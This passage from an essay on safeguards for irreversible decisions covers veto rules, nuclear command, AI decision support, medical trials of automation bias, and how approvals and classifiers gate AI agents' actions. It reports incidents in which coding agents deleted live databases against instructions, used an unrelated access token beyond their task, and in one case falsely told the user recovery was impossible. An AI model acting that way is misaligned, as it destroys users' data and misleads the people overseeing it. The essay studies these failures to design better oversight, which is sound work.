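If any one of several reviewers can stop an act, a fault that only one of them notices is enough to stop it. But one mistaken objection can also block a good act. In the earlier example of three reviewers, requiring all of them to agree blocked 27 per cent of good acts, compared with about 3 per cent under majority rule. However, a majority can override the one specialist who understands the problem. The result also depends on who votes. Thiokol's four managers approved the launch, but most of its engineers opposed it, so a majority vote among the engineers would have stopped it.

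A single veto can also be abused. In the old Polish–Lithuanian parliament, any member could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers and rich nobles bribed members to do so, and in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any laws. The danger is greatest when a veto is final, needs no reasons and has no consequences for its holder.

One compromise is to let any reviewer pause the act but not cancel it. The reviewer must give reasons, and a senior official who has read them must decide in writing whether to go ahead. A mistaken objection then causes a delay instead of a refusal. The organisation can prevent endless delay by allowing only one pause on the same evidence. It can also prevent a reversal like Thiokol's by requiring new evidence before anyone overturns a "no-go". The compromise still depends on the senior official, who may share the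 enthusiasm of those who want to act.

Anonymous objections are useful where junior staff have reason to fear retaliation. But nobody can ask an anonymous objector for details, and in a small team everyone may guess who it was. Anonymity also makes it easier to obstruct a project out of spite. Named dissent allows a proper argument and leaves a record of who was right, but some people will keep quiet. An organisation can combine the two by collecting anonymous written judgements before the discussion and then asking for named ones. If six of eight people privately write "no-go" but only one says so aloud, the chairman knows something is wrong.

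A reviewer inside the chain of command knows the work and hears about problems early, but her career may depend on the people whose decisions she has to stop. An outsider is freer to object but may learn of a problem too late, or not understand it. NASA tries to get both advantages through its technical authority, which uses specialists who work closely with a programme but do not answer to its managers. That independence lasts only while it is funded. A government can weaken a review office by cutting its staff, without changing any rule, as the US Defense Department did with its civilian-protection staff.

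Even a powerful reviewer needs time to examine the evidence. The Thiokol engineers had about three hours between the first telephone conference and the second to prepare their charts, and wrote some of them by hand. A minimum review period should start when the reviewer receives the evidence, and restart if the evidence or the proposal changes materially. A rule against reversing a "no-go" within twelve hours of a launch would have kept Challenger on the ground that morning. Since waiting can also do harm, the rules should specify in advance who can shorten the period and on what grounds. They should also specify what happens if the period ends without a decision, and for a rocket launch the default should be to wait.

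### A check on the person at the top

All of these arrangements assume that somebody senior can settle a dispute, so they don't show how to check the most senior person. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, US doctrine gives the president authority over nuclear operations. As noted earlier, nobody else has to agree to a launch, and the president may have only minutes to decide.

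Major Harold Hering, whose question about the president's sanity was mentioned earlier, was training to join a missile crew in late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president. The Air Force told a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". He has since insisted that he would have obeyed and only wanted to know what checks existed above him. James Schlesinger, Nixon's last defence secretary, later said that he had told commanders to consult him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. This improvised check had doubtful legal force, and nobody knows whether it would have worked.

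Hering's question was reasonable, but a launch officer can check only that an order is authentic, so the question needs to be answered before the order reaches the officer. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, said that officers could refuse an illegal order, but he could not say exactly what would happen next. The following year, the political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman proposed that, before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary should certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal.

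The main objection to requiring a second person's consent is that it weakens deterrence. An enemy might believe that the second person would refuse, or might try to kill that person before attacking. A small chance of refusal should matter little. If retaliation would do the attacker 100 times more harm than a successful attack would do it good, the expected harm exceeds the expected gain even when the chance of retaliation is only 2 per cent. An enemy who could reliably kill the second person is a more serious problem, because that might reduce the chance of retaliation to almost zero. A line of successors would help, as would requiring the second consent only for first use, when there is usually more time. But the president would then decide alone when sensors report an attack and only minutes remain, which is when a false alarm is most dangerous.

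AI could extend the problem from nuclear weapons to other military forces. Stefan Torges argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (published by the research organisation Forethought in October 2026) that armies depend on obedience but also benefit from a little independence. Soldiers can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. If AI systems that always obey replace them, one hacker, one plotter or one faulty system at the top could control much of the force. His proposed safeguards include requiring more than one party's consent to commit the force, or letting lower-level systems refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

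Torges accepts that a force whose parts follow their own judgement would stop acting as a whole, so the grounds for refusal have to be narrow. But narrow grounds will miss some of the worst mistakes. An order to respond to an attack may be lawful even if the attack is a false alarm, and a system that checks only legality would carry it out. If thousands of drones run the same AI model, their refusals are not independent, and an enemy who learned how to trigger a refusal might disable them all at once. A second person would avoid that weakness if they could see the original evidence and had time to examine it.

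Torges expects commanders to welcome protection against hackers, which preserves their control, but to resist checks on their own orders. Commanders usually have to agree to such checks, so the best time to introduce them may be before anyone knows who will command the force.

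## Choosing what the AI does and when people see its answer

People with the power to stop a decision may depend on an AI system for what they know about it. The system can advise them before they judge a case, check the case after they judge it, choose which cases they see, or stop an act they have approved. One program could do all four jobs, but each job prevents and causes different errors.

### Four roles

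| Role | What the AI does | Errors it can reduce | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Gives its answer before the person judges | Wrongful action and wrongful inaction, when the advice is right | Either kind, when people follow wrong advice |
| Second reader | Gives its answer after the person has recorded theirs | Oversights by the person | Correct judgements that the person abandons |
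| Filter | Decides which cases people see | Errors from tiredness or lack of time | Bad cases that nobody looks at |
| Gate | Blocks or queries an act, but cannot start one | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction, through mistaken blocks and delays |

An adviser that is usually right can still do more harm than good. Suppose it prevents 5 errors in every 100 cases where its advice is right, and causes 40 in every 100 where its advice is wrong. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it prevents about 4.8 errors and causes 2 in every 100 cases overall. But if most of the errors it prevents are needless delays, and the ones it causes are wrongful actions nine times as bad, it does almost four times as much harm as good.

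A second reader is useful only if a disagreement leads to something, such as the person reconsidering or someone else deciding.

A filter mainly saves work. Suppose 50 of 10,000 cases need action, and a tired person who reads all 10,000 notices 35 of the 50 (70 per cent). A filter might pass on only the 1,000 most suspicious cases, including 45 of the 50, and a less hurried person might notice 36 of those 45 (80 per cent). That person finds about as many cases with a tenth of the reading. However, no one sees the other five, and if they share some unusual feature, reading the filtered cases more carefully will never find cases of that kind.

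A gate's weakness is that most of its queries can be mistaken when bad acts are rare. If one proposed act in 100 is bad, and the gate queries 95 per cent of bad acts and 10 per cent of good ones, only about 9 per cent of its queries are justified. People may then dismiss queries out of habit. Warnings that urge action have the same problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent test found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not notice these error rates because they saw one alert at a time.

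### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently, and may hold a meeting to settle difficult cases. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, there are too few radiologists for this work, and they read hundreds of mammograms a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

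The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether a program could decide which examinations needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19. The program gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers as they read, so the trial cannot separate the effect of this help from the effect of changing the number of readers.

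Sánchez summarises the trial's published analyses. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, an increase of about 29 per cent. Their reading workload was 44 per cent lower, which, if workload is counted as the number of readings, means about 12 per cent of examinations still had two readers. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

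To check whether halving the human reading would let more cancers through, the trial counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin.

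The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and the AI group did have fewer, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), though the researchers report these figures only descriptively.

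With AI support, sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. But screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused illness. Finding these harmless cancers, called overdiagnosis, also raises the measured sensitivity. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

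In *Performance across different versions*, the program version used in MASAI gave the top score to only 45 per cent of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55 per cent would have had one reader. A second reader might not have helped much, since many of these cancers are invisible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined 119 such mammograms from Switzerland and saw signs of cancer in only 31 per cent, even with hindsight. At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial provides no evidence for letting AI clear women without anyone reading their mammograms.

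Other researchers have tested AI as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case went to the consensus meeting if the AI's score was high enough, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI, but they still have to read just as many mammograms.

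### Why the results may not carry over

Breast screening suits AI assistance better than many irreversible decisions do, because programmes screen huge numbers of similar cases and find out within about two years which cancers they missed. Even so, a trial of more than 100,000 women recorded only about 175 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), too few to show whether AI support had lowered the rate. Nobody could run such a trial for an event expected once in a century, such as a missile attack, or collect enough real examples to train the program.

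A suspicious mammogram leads to further tests before anyone operates, so there is time to correct most false alarms. There may be no such stage after a program recommends a missile strike. An enemy, unlike a tumour, can also study how the program recognises a launcher, then hide real launchers from it or build decoys. Its accuracy on past examples would then be a poor guide to its accuracy in use.

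Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked area in seconds, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this hypothesis is right, an officer with three minutes to assess a complicated warning is in a much worse position than a radiologist with a marked image.

### Do people and AI do better together?

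In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the loss occurred in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. The combination usually beat both when the person was better alone, but it usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

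Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most used simple classifiers that predate today's language models. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear loss or gain, which might have meant that the problem was disappearing.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated earlier research on people working with AI, this time for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

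The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an organisation often does not know in advance which will do better. In a small experiment, the higher score may also be partly luck. The average combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, which are not equally important for an irreversible decision. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested are probably out of date.

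Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which is a more useful finding for designers. The researchers call it exploratory, since the experiments that divided the task may have differed in other ways too. It makes sense, because when a person and an AI do the same job, someone has to decide which to believe, and may choose the less accurate one.

Some combinations of people and AI do better than either without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model and a standard ordering formula scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives, people with the formula or the model with the formula. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 58 doctors trained to use language models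 worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent, though the low unaided score left plenty of room for improvement.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a live AI assistant with 13 Spanish family doctors, who spoke to simulated patients with difficult conditions. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three about 75 per cent of the time with the assistant, compared with 62 per cent without it, and consultations with it took 10.7 per cent longer. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which somewhat exaggerates its benefit. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

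### When the advice is wrong

An average gain can hide the cases in which the AI misleads people. Researchers usually study these cases by planting errors in the AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

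The doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for the others. These averages include three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the other three.

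The course did not make doctors immune to wrong AI advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group of doctors working without AI, so it did not test whether wrong advice is worse than none. An earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations made them less accurate than they were without AI, while correct ones made them much more accurate.

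Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a clinic, because a real screening program would be wrong far less often and no patient's health depended on the answers.

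An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another small study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. This is especially dangerous when a process relies on a person to catch what the AI misses.

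People can make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it, so not every shared mistake is automation bias. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors with the assistant gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 55.8 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Doctors who never saw its suggestion made the same mistake 38.8 per cent of the time, because the cases themselves were misleading. The difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice from people can also mislead doctors. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

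Evidence from real clinics is scarcer but more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that looked for signs of doctors copying the chatbot's assessments. Researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a bad suggestion, and those cases matter most when the decision cannot be undone.

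### Losing the skill to do without

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark these growths on the screen. In one randomised trial described by Sánchez, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

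Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after, when its use had become routine. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

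The study cannot establish that AI caused the drop, because it did not randomly assign anyone. The patients examined without AI may have differed before and after AI was introduced, and the season had changed. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could not adjust for everything. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill and merely looked less carefully when the prompts were missing. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts. Sánchez found no other study that measured deskilling in doctors directly, and describes this one as an early signal.

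If both colonoscopy results were correct and applied in the same hospital, the adenoma detection rate would rise by 14 points in examinations with AI and fall by 6 points in those without it. The hospital would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 30 per cent of examinations. That trade-off is good for routine work, but bad for an organisation that keeps people involved mainly so they can take over when the machine fails.

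### Remedies and their costs

One way to try to stop people from anchoring on an AI's answer is to have them record their own first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then set out where its analysis and the doctor's agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources alone, 82 per cent when they answered before the AI and 85 per cent when the AI went first.

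The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the decisions that matter most to patients, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors did 8.9 per cent better when they saw the AI's answer first. Giving their own answer first took doctors about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among those who followed the instructions. On this evidence, recording one's own judgement first does not improve average accuracy.

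That weakens the case for answering first less than it seems to. The AI was usually right, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped, and the researchers planted no errors to show what happens when it is wrong. Answering first also leaves a record of what the AI changed. Everett and colleagues found that scores on the important decisions rose in 52 cases after doctors consulted the AI and fell in 12. An organisation can't make this comparison unless it collects the first answer. When an act cannot be undone, answering first is worth a minute and a half.

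The trial also found that the doctors' answers influenced the system's. When doctors went first, the system saw their diagnoses before it produced its own. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. This made its agreement much less useful as a check. An AI used as a second reader should give its answer without seeing the person's.

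Another remedy is to show evidence before a verdict. A program might show an engineer the last ten times anyone used a database before giving its view that the database is safe to delete. The support for this is indirect. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people when the AI explained its answers, but *Cognitive reshaping* warns that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Sánchez adds that an explanation constructed after a prediction may not reflect how the program reached it. Raw evidence that a person can check is therefore safer than a fluent justification. However, the person has to do more of the judging, which loses some of the time the AI was meant to save.

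Showing uncertainty has better support. Gitau (2026) gives the example, in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, of a program that rates a bone marrow cell as 52 per cent likely to be a plasma cell, a type that doctors count when diagnosing a blood cancer. If the program reports only "plasma cell", the doctor cannot tell how uncertain that answer is. It could instead show the figure or decline to answer. But the figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. Gitau notes that image-recognition programs tend to be overconfident.

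*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, a more recent model than the other trials used. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on tests, and a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit might be small.

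The rating was an average from three other language models, and running them adds expense. It may also work less well outside the trial, because other models have a fair chance of spotting a deliberate error but often share the same natural mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake would make a doctor more confident in it.

Practising without AI is the obvious remedy for deskilling, but none of these studies tested whether it works. The drawbacks depend on how people practise. If AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas by 14 percentage points, and a hospital switched it off for a tenth of its colonoscopies, doctors would miss adenomas in about 1.4 more of every 100 patients. Practising on recorded cases with known answers would avoid those misses and show who was losing the skill. But it takes staff time, and people may try harder when they know they are being tested.

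Gitau also recommends making disagreement easy. Many systems let people accept a recommendation with one click but require a written explanation for rejecting it. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes the bias towards accepting, though over hundreds of routine decisions people will probably start pasting in the same sentence.

### When a human override adds errors

All these remedies assume that the person's judgement is worth protecting, but sometimes the AI is better. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In the Pakistani trial where a language model greatly helped doctors, the model alone did 11.5 points better than the doctors who used it. Medical Economics reports a study in which a later model, o3, ranked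 the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for 20 doctors who reviewed many of them. If patients' lives depend on the answer, letting the doctor overrule the model seems hard to defend.

These comparisons give the AI an advantage because somebody had already chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is much of a doctor's work in practice. The setting also matters, since Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and doctors who used it in a structured way. An AI with high average accuracy can still do badly on particular kinds of case. A person has good reason to overrule a more accurate system when she has information the system was not given, such as that a sensor was under repair that morning.

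But the objection is valid, though incomplete. Suppose that acting is right in half of all cases, and that the AI judges correctly 95 per cent of the time and the person 85 per cent, both when acting is right and when it is wrong. Suppose also that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 77 per cent of the time. If the person always prevails, accuracy is 85 per cent instead of the 95 per cent the AI achieves alone, so the organisation gains no accuracy from the AI system it paid for.

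The answer changes when one error is much worse than the other. If wrongly acting is nine times as bad as wrongly holding back, an act should go ahead only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. That probability is 77 per cent when the AI recommends acting and the person objects, and 23 per cent when the AI recommends holding back and the person wants to act. Both are below 90 per cent, so the act should not go ahead in either case. The person should therefore be able to block an act the AI recommends, despite being the poorer judge, but should not be able to start one the AI advises against.

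Compared with letting the AI decide alone, this veto doubles errors from 5 to 10 in every 100 decisions, but it cuts wrongful actions from 2.5 to about 0.4. If a wrongful inaction counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful action as 9, the total harm falls from 25 to about 13. Someone who judged the arrangement by accuracy alone would remove the veto, which would roughly double the harm.

The benefit depends on the person making different mistakes from the AI. If their errors had a correlation of about 0.4, the AI would be right in 90 per cent of disagreements, and the person's objection would no longer justify stopping. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a case could easily reach that correlation.

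## Approving the irreversible actions of AI agents

A person can veto an AI's recommendation only if it isn't carried out until they answer. An AI agent acts on its own, sometimes hundreds of times in an afternoon, and nobody can study every action. Its designer has to decide which actions must wait for a person, and what happens if an action taken without approval turns out to be a mistake.

### Where the permission prompt sits

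The language model inside an agent only produces text. Some of this text includes tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to run a command, change a file or send a message. Ordinary software reads each request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. A permission prompt pauses this software before it carries out a request, so that the user can see the request and approve or refuse it.

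Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally paused for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative", but it prevents users from leaving a long task to run unattended. Users can avoid interruptions by permanently allowing a type of command or by turning the prompts off.

An approval prompt covers less than it seems to. If the user lets the agent run a program it has just written, that one approval covers everything in the program. The prompt also does not change what other computers will accept. A database will carry out any request that comes with a valid credential, such as a password or an access token (a string of characters that works like a password). An agent's authority therefore depends on the credentials it can find, regardless of what the user meant it to do.

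### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

An action is freely reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, within moments, before anyone has relied on the changed one. It is reversible at a cost if someone can repair the main loss, but only by spending time or money or giving up recent work. Otherwise it is irreversible. The same action can belong to any of the three classes:

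| Action | Freely reversible | Reversible at a cost | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Version control holds the latest version | The newest backup is from last night | No other copy exists |
| Deleting a database | It is an unused test copy | It is live, and a tested backup exists | It is live, and the backups went with it |
| Uploading a report | It goes to the user's own folder | It goes to the wrong colleague, who deletes it | It goes to a public website |
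| Writing to a customer | The message is a draft | The message has gone out, but only to a test address that staff must clear | The customer has read it |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system for approving an AI agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, since people can review the edits through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that blocks any action that looks destructive or goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot affect its decision.

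How a command should be classified can depend on the state of the project. One common command discards all unsaved changes, which is harmless if there are none. A classifier that used only command names would get such cases wrong, so the classifier now also receives the project's current status.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

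The agent could do this because the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing during a "code freeze". He had also told it not to proceed without human approval. But these were only instructions in a conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent wrongly replied that this was impossible. He recovered the data himself, so the deletion was reversible with some effort, but a false report like this could make such a loss permanent if people stop trying to recover the data and the backup expires. They should get information about recovery from the hosting company or its documentation, not from the agent that caused the damage. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence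 of what went wrong, because it came from the same unreliable source.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and live databases, better restoration tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now keeps its editor connected to the development database after an app goes live. This change matters most because it protects live data even when an agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze, since a user who leaves that mode is unprotected again.

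### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

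Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and nobody saw a request to approve the deletion. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but, as in the Replit case, no technical control enforced this.

Crane thought the newest recoverable backup was three months old, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue'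 AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

Railway already gave users who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, and it also delays deleting the backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to one project or environment, but that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the live database. But a token for managing live web addresses needs access to the live environment, and that limit would not necessarily stop it from being used to delete data there. Tokens limited to particular operations, which Crane demanded, would suit this case better.

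### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. These figures do not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if only one in a hundred warranted refusal.

In one test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while the software showed them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session but about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a decline usually called approval fatigue. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

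Anthropic was measuring its own product and explaining why it had made the classifier the default for many users. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not have destroyed their own work. People protecting their own database might do better, though probably not well enough to rely on after fifty prompts.

These quick human approvals would have added little to the classifier. People refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 89.6 per cent of dangerous commands instead of 89 per cent. A person who saw only a few difficult requests might catch more of them, but the experiment did not test that.

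The classifier makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as "clean up" a set of proposed changes, as permission for a destructive command. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

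Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' agents and found that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. About 73 per cent of all the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, probably an overestimate. Claude made these classifications from individual calls and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. The data cover only one company's models and end in early 2026.

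Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. The real chance is probably lower because such actions tend to occur together, for example when an agent sends a batch of emails.

The same study found that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring and argues that people need to be able to step in when it matters but don't need to approve every action. This is reasonable for work that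 people can undo, but being able to step in would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

### When the person watches and still agrees

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that in February 2026 he watched Claude Code announce the command that destroyed the platform. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it controls in a state file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of everything. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.

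Grigorev then copied the old state file across. He did not notice that the agent had started using it, which put the live platform under Terraform's control again. The agent proposed deleting everything Terraform had created, saying this would be simpler. That seemed logical to him, and he let it run. It deleted the servers, the database and all the backups he could see, along with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found another copy and restored it 24 hours later.

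Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, but closer attention to its message might not have prevented the deletion, because the message did not list the servers the command would delete. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had also rejected Claude's advice to keep two projects separate. Had he kept them separate, the cleanup would not have involved the course platform.

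### Fewer prompts and longer reviews

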